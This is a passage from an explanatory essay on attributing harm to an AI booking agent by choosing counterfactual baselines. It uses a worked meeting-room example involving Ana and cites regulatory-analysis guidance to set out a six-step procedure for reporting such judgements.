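If evaluators may choose the baseline, they can report anything from a loss of five slots to a gain of one. The AI's supplier will prefer a comparison with the secretary, and Ana will prefer one with the day before deployment. Someone could reasonably argue that one baseline, probably inaction, should serve every purpose, so that nobody can pick a baseline to get the result they want.

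An earlier edition of the agency's guidelines, EPA (2010), recommended a single baseline in most cases because it gives a clear point of comparison and an unequivocal result. That edition allowed more than one baseline in a few situations, such as when there is no single reasonable description of the world without the regulation. Beckers and colleagues raise a related objection to the method of Richens and colleagues, which is that letting the evaluator choose which causal paths to count adds a degree of freedom the evaluator can use to tailor the results.

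The worry is justified, but a single baseline would often not fit the question being asked. If inaction were always the baseline, Ana's remedy would be two slots, one more than the rules promise her. Management could erase the AI's measured effect on her by rewriting the rules if they were always the baseline.

An evaluator could avoid choosing a baseline by always reporting the largest loss under any of them. Richens and colleagues considered a similar way of making harm independent of the default action and found it undesirable in every example they explored. In Ana's case, reporting the largest loss would give five slots and attribute the effects of the builders' work to the AI.

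Dale Whittington, who writes on benefit-cost analysis, shares the concern that analysts may choose a baseline strategically, but he recommends using several as standard practice because this makes the assumptions more transparent. He was commenting on a US government circular about regulatory analysis. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) reports that the government issued a revision in November 2023, then withdrew it in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 text. An official baseline for AI could change just as quickly.

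Using several baselines doesn't settle which figure should decide the matter. That should depend on the purpose of the judgement, and the party being judged should not get to choose the purpose. If Ana asks whether anyone broke the rules, the supplier can't answer that a secretary would have booked more, because that is a reply to a buyer's question.

### Reporting the judgement

An evaluator can report a judgement in six steps:

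1. Name the person and say whether the AI works for them. The EPA advises that a group whose costs count should also have its benefits counted, so if the report includes slots Ana lost, it should include any that the AI opened to her.
2. List the options and their dates, including any particular one the person needed, such as Thursday at three.
3. State the measure, whether gains can cancel losses, and what the measure leaves out.
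4. State the purpose and the baseline that follows from it, before calculating the result. Say whether the baseline figure comes from records or is an estimate.
5. List the other causes and what each contributed.
6. Repeat the calculation with a second baseline, preferably the one the other side would choose, and name the fact that accounts for the difference.

For an audit of Ana's case, the result might read:

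This week Ana could book three slots in the meeting room, but not Thursday at three, which she needed. According to the calendar, she could have booked five if the AI had made no bookings, so the AI took two slots from her. Repairs took another three. We estimate that she would have had two slots with a secretary in the AI's place, because the secretary would have booked three.

Some results suggest that the evaluator has made a mistake and should check her work. If the loss is larger than anything the AI could have caused, as when two bookings appear to take five slots from Ana, the baseline probably includes someone else's actions. The same is likely if the loss changes even though the AI's behaviour stays the same. If every action scores zero and Ana still can't get a room, the evaluator has probably left earlier bookings out of the comparison.

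The evaluator should be equally suspicious of a verdict that depends on a number nobody can support. The estimate that the secretary would have booked three slots makes the AI look better than the secretary. At two slots they would be equal, and at one the AI would be worse, so the evaluator should ask to see the secretary's old calendars. If there are none, she should report that she doesn't know whether Ana would have been better off with the secretary.
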